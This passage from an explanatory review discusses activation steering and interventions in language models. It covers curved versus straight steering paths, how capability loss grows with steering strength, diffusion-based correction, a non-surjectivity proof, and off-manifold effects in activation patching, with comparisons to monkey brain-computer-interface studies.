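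The straight line and the labelled curve had almost the same energy, and the straight line was slightly better for months and ages. This apparent failure to replicate Wurgaft and colleagues' main result is weak evidence against it, because neither path steered the model well. On the weekday task, the model's most likely next word was a weekday at only 4 percent of the points on the straight line and 5 percent on the curve. Oozeer and colleagues point out that a method that hardly moves the model will stay close to its natural outputs by default. It is unclear why the labelled curve worked so much less well here than in the original study. The energies are also much smaller than in the original, so they can be compared safely only within each study.

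The encoder's path moved the model, but it had an unfair advantage because it replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation, while the other two methods changed only the part within 64 principal components. For letters and ages, it scored worse on energy even though it reached the target more reliably. A method can produce natural outputs along the way without having a strong effect at the end, or the reverse.

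Straight steering should also do well where the activation manifold is nearly flat, as any smooth manifold is over a short enough distance. *Curveball Steering*, a 2026 paper, reports that in tests on two small models, its curved steering method helped most where the manifold was highly curved.

Vogels and colleagues still steer activations in a straight line but limit the distance. They model the activations that go with the desired behaviour as a cloud and choose the largest α that keeps the steered activation inside it. The cloud's edge is set so that 95 percent of those activations fall inside, with distance from the centre measured relative to the cloud's spread in each direction. For example, a one-dimensional cloud with its centre at 4 and a standard deviation of 1 has its upper edge at about 6. If v = 4, an activation at 0 reaches that edge with α = 1.5, and an activation at 3 reaches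 it with α = 0.75.

Averaged over seven datasets, this method scored higher than steering with a fixed α in all six models tested, and higher than another adaptive method in five of the six. It did worse on some individual datasets. Still, staying near the models' usual activations did not generally weaken the steering, and it did not require a curved path.

### What happens as steering gets stronger

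Strong steering tends to make a model's text repetitive or incoherent. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated this loss of capability from the intended effect. For each prompt, they took two matched answers, one showing the target trait and one showing its opposite. They called the log-odds of the first answer over the second "preference", and used the combined probability of the two to measure "utility". If the answers have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, the odds on the trait are 3 to 1 and the combined probability is 0.04. If strong steering changes the probabilities to 0.0009 and 0.0001, the odds rise to 9 to 1 but the combined probability falls to 0.001.

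In two models with 7 and 9 billion weights, preference rose almost linearly with α at first and then levelled off. Utility peaked near α = 0 and fell in both directions. Xu and colleagues explain both patterns by assuming that activations become less usable as they move away from a manifold:

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)⁻ᵖ

preference = (kα + b)D(α) + c

utility = b′D(α) + c′

Here D is the activation's usability, which equals 1 at α₀, where the steering line meets the manifold. L sets how quickly usability falls, and p sets how steeply it keeps falling at large distances. The constant k measures how well the steering vector lines up with the trait, and the remaining letters are constants.

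With α₀ = 0, L = 4, p = ½, k = 1 and b = c = 0, preference is 0.49, 1.41 and 1.90 at strengths of 0.5, 2 and 6, while D is 0.97, 0.71 and 0.32. Tripling the strength from 2 to 6 raises preference by about a third and cuts usability by more than half.

These equations fitted the measurements closely, with R² above 0.95 in most settings and 0.83 in the worst. But Xu and colleagues assumed the manifold exists and never measured an activation's distance from it. The preference equation has nine adjustable constants, counting separate values of α₀, L and p for the positive and negative sides, so it could fit many smooth curves. The good fit confirms how capability falls as steering gets stronger, but it doesn't show that distance from a manifold causes the fall.

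A more direct test of that explanation is to make the steered activations more natural and see whether the text improves. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) corrected activations with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. They trained it to remove random noise that they had added to a billion activations from ordinary web text. To correct a steered activation, they mix it with an equal part of fresh noise, then use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The result resembles natural activations but keeps enough of the original to preserve the effect of the steering.

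With this correction, a Llama model with 8 billion weights expressed the intended concept more strongly at the same level of fluency, as rated by another language model. This held on average across 500 steering directions, and also for three character traits. In a smaller Llama model, diffusion models trained with more computing power improved steering further.

This is better evidence that unnatural activations cause some of the damage, because Luo and colleagues changed the activations and compared the results at equal fluency. The correction helped most with very large pushes, where the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation. It matters less for small steps, where Xu and colleagues found a nearly linear effect and little loss of utility. The correction also made the language model's predictions slightly worse when applied to ordinary, unsteered activations.

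### No prompt produces exactly the steered state

In a stricter sense, almost all steering takes a model outside the states it could otherwise reach. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, with probability 1, no prompt could produce the steered activation.

The proof begins by counting the possible prompts. A model accepts prompts up to some maximum length, made from a fixed list of tokens, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Each prompt produces one activation per token. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space with thousands of dimensions, and nearly all of the space lies between them.

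Mishra and colleagues still have to show that steering doesn't happen to land on one of the points. For any two prompts, they consider the squared distance

g = |r′ − (r + v)|²

where r + v is the steered activation for one prompt and r′ is the natural activation for the other. This distance depends on the model's weights through a function so smooth that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They construct one set of weights for which g is not zero, which rules out the first possibility. Weights that start at random values therefore have zero probability of producing a match. An earlier proof by other researchers lets them extend the result to trained models.

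The argument covers random vectors and difference-of-means vectors. A researcher could choose v so that the steered activation matches another prompt's at one token, but the two sequences of activations would almost surely differ at the next token.

They also tried to find matching prompts for three small models, with 10 prompts for each of two steering vectors. One method recovers a prompt from its activations by testing every token at each position. It worked for natural activations but failed at the first token for steered ones. When they took the closest token at each position anyway, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model then behaved as it does without steering.

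Another test put up to 64 examples of the desired behaviour in the prompt. With enough examples, the model's behaviour changed much as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. Long prompts change activations for many reasons, so the overall distance is a crude comparison. Still, the test suggests that quite different internal states can produce similar behaviour.

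The theorem has less bearing on the quality of steering than it seems to, because it concerns only exact matches and holds for tiny steps as well as huge ones. A steered activation could lie extremely close to a natural one, and the later layers might process the two identically. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. The points on Wurgaft and colleagues' fitted curve are probably off-manifold in this sense too, because they come from averages and interpolation rather than from any single prompt. The proof also does not cover the rounding of numbers in real computers, although the searches also failed in a model with heavily rounded weights.

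Mishra and colleagues conclude that if steering makes a model misbehave in a safety test, it doesn't follow that a user could cause the same misbehaviour with a prompt. This is logically correct, but the theorem doesn't show that no prompt could cause it, since a prompt can lead to the same behaviour without producing the same activations.

### Can an intervention succeed for the wrong reason?

Researchers also change activations to find out how a model works. In activation patching, they replace part of an activation with the corresponding part of the activation from another input and see whether the output changes as expected. If it does, they usually conclude that this part carries the relevant information when the model runs normally. But the model may never enter the altered state on its own.

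Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily interventions can push a model's activations outside their natural range. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They prove that the same problem arises for almost every shape if researchers try enough combinations. Three common methods also produced unnatural activations in real models, and some of these interventions still changed the output exactly as intended.

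Unnatural activations are sometimes harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, and the unnatural part n satisfies Wn = 0, then

W(h + n) = Wh + Wn = Wh

and the layer responds as though n were not there.

The harmful case involves a pathway that is normally inactive. Suppose a model produces an answer whenever h₁ is above 1. It also has a leftover connection that produces the same answer whenever h₂ is above 5, but h₂ never exceeds 1 in normal use. A researcher who adds 6 to h₂ gets the answer and may wrongly conclude that the model normally uses h₂ to decide, when the intervention actually worked through the leftover connection.

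*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts that Makelov and colleagues constructed a concrete example of this, and that Wu and colleagues then disputed how often such cases arise in practice. Grant and colleagues answer that using the silent pathway is fine if a researcher only wants to control the model's answer and the pathway has no hidden side effects, but it becomes a problem when the researcher claims to have found the model's normal mechanism.

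As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues also propose adding a penalty during the search for an intervention to keep the altered activations closer to natural ones. In a model with 7 billion weights, this made the activations less unnatural without making the intervention less accurate. The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful departures because they had no general way to tell them apart. Staying near natural activations lowers the risk of activating a silent pathway, but it does not prove that the researcher has found the right mechanism.

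### What the monkeys' results imply for steering

In the 2014 experiment, monkeys had to produce activity that suited a fixed decoder, and a hard pattern was one they could not generate within a few hours. In steering, the researcher writes the pattern directly into a network with frozen weights, so the network does not have to learn to produce it. The result depends on how the later layers respond to a state that the earlier layers did not produce.

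The two systems also turn activity into output differently. The monkeys' decoder was a linear rule that handled unfamiliar patterns as reliably as familiar ones. A language model's later layers are nonlinear and were fitted to natural activations during training, so their response to an unnatural one is harder to predict. The main danger in steering is therefore that the later layers will respond unreliably, a problem the monkeys' task did not have.

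The BCI result is weak evidence about steering, even though both fields use the word "manifold", because either result could have turned out differently without affecting the other. If the monkeys had learned every outside-manifold decoder within an hour, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would still cut through the middle of the loop. If language models had tolerated any change to their activations, the monkeys would still have struggled to produce new patterns. Oozeer and colleagues claim only that a low-dimensional approximation is useful, not that a true smooth manifold exists in a language model.

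Experiments that stimulate neurons resemble steering more closely. Mishra and colleagues compare steering to a device that moves muscles by external stimulation, bypassing natural motor control. Jazayeri and Afraz's distinction between on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations applies to steering almost unchanged. But brains may respond differently to a perturbation, because connections among neurons can pull activity back towards its usual states, as they seem to do in the mouse hypothalamus. A language model computes each layer once per token, so it has no such loop within a layer. Later layers may dampen a disturbance, but Luo and colleagues still improved the results by training a separate network to correct it.

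One lesson does carry over to language models, which is that researchers need to know which states a system reaches as well as which dimensions it uses. The flat subspace included activity that the monkeys could not produce within a day, and the steering experiments suggest that the span of a model's usual activations also includes states in which the model does not work normally.

Variance alone is probably a poor guide to both learning and steering. In Gurnani's simulations, learning depended on controllability instead. The effect of steering depends on how strongly the later layers respond to the steered direction. A direction with almost no natural variance may have no effect, as when Wn = 0, or a large one, as with the silent pathway, so researchers have to measure the response in the model they want to steer.

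The 2014 experiment matched the two kinds of decoder for how much they disrupted control at first, which would also be worth copying in steering studies. Comparisons of steering methods often lack this kind of matching. The straight and curved paths in Oozeer and colleagues' study seemed natural partly because they hardly changed the model's answers. A better test would compare the side effects of two interventions that change the target behaviour by the same amount, one that stays near natural activations and one that does not.

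This test is most needed for the traits that people want to steer. The clearest evidence for curved paths comes from weekdays, ages and bell curves, where researchers know the correct order and can check every intermediate state. Nobody yet knows what lies halfway between refusing a request and granting it, or whether a model passes through any such state without steering. Luo and colleagues' results with character traits suggest that staying near natural activations can also help with these traits, at least when the steering is strong.
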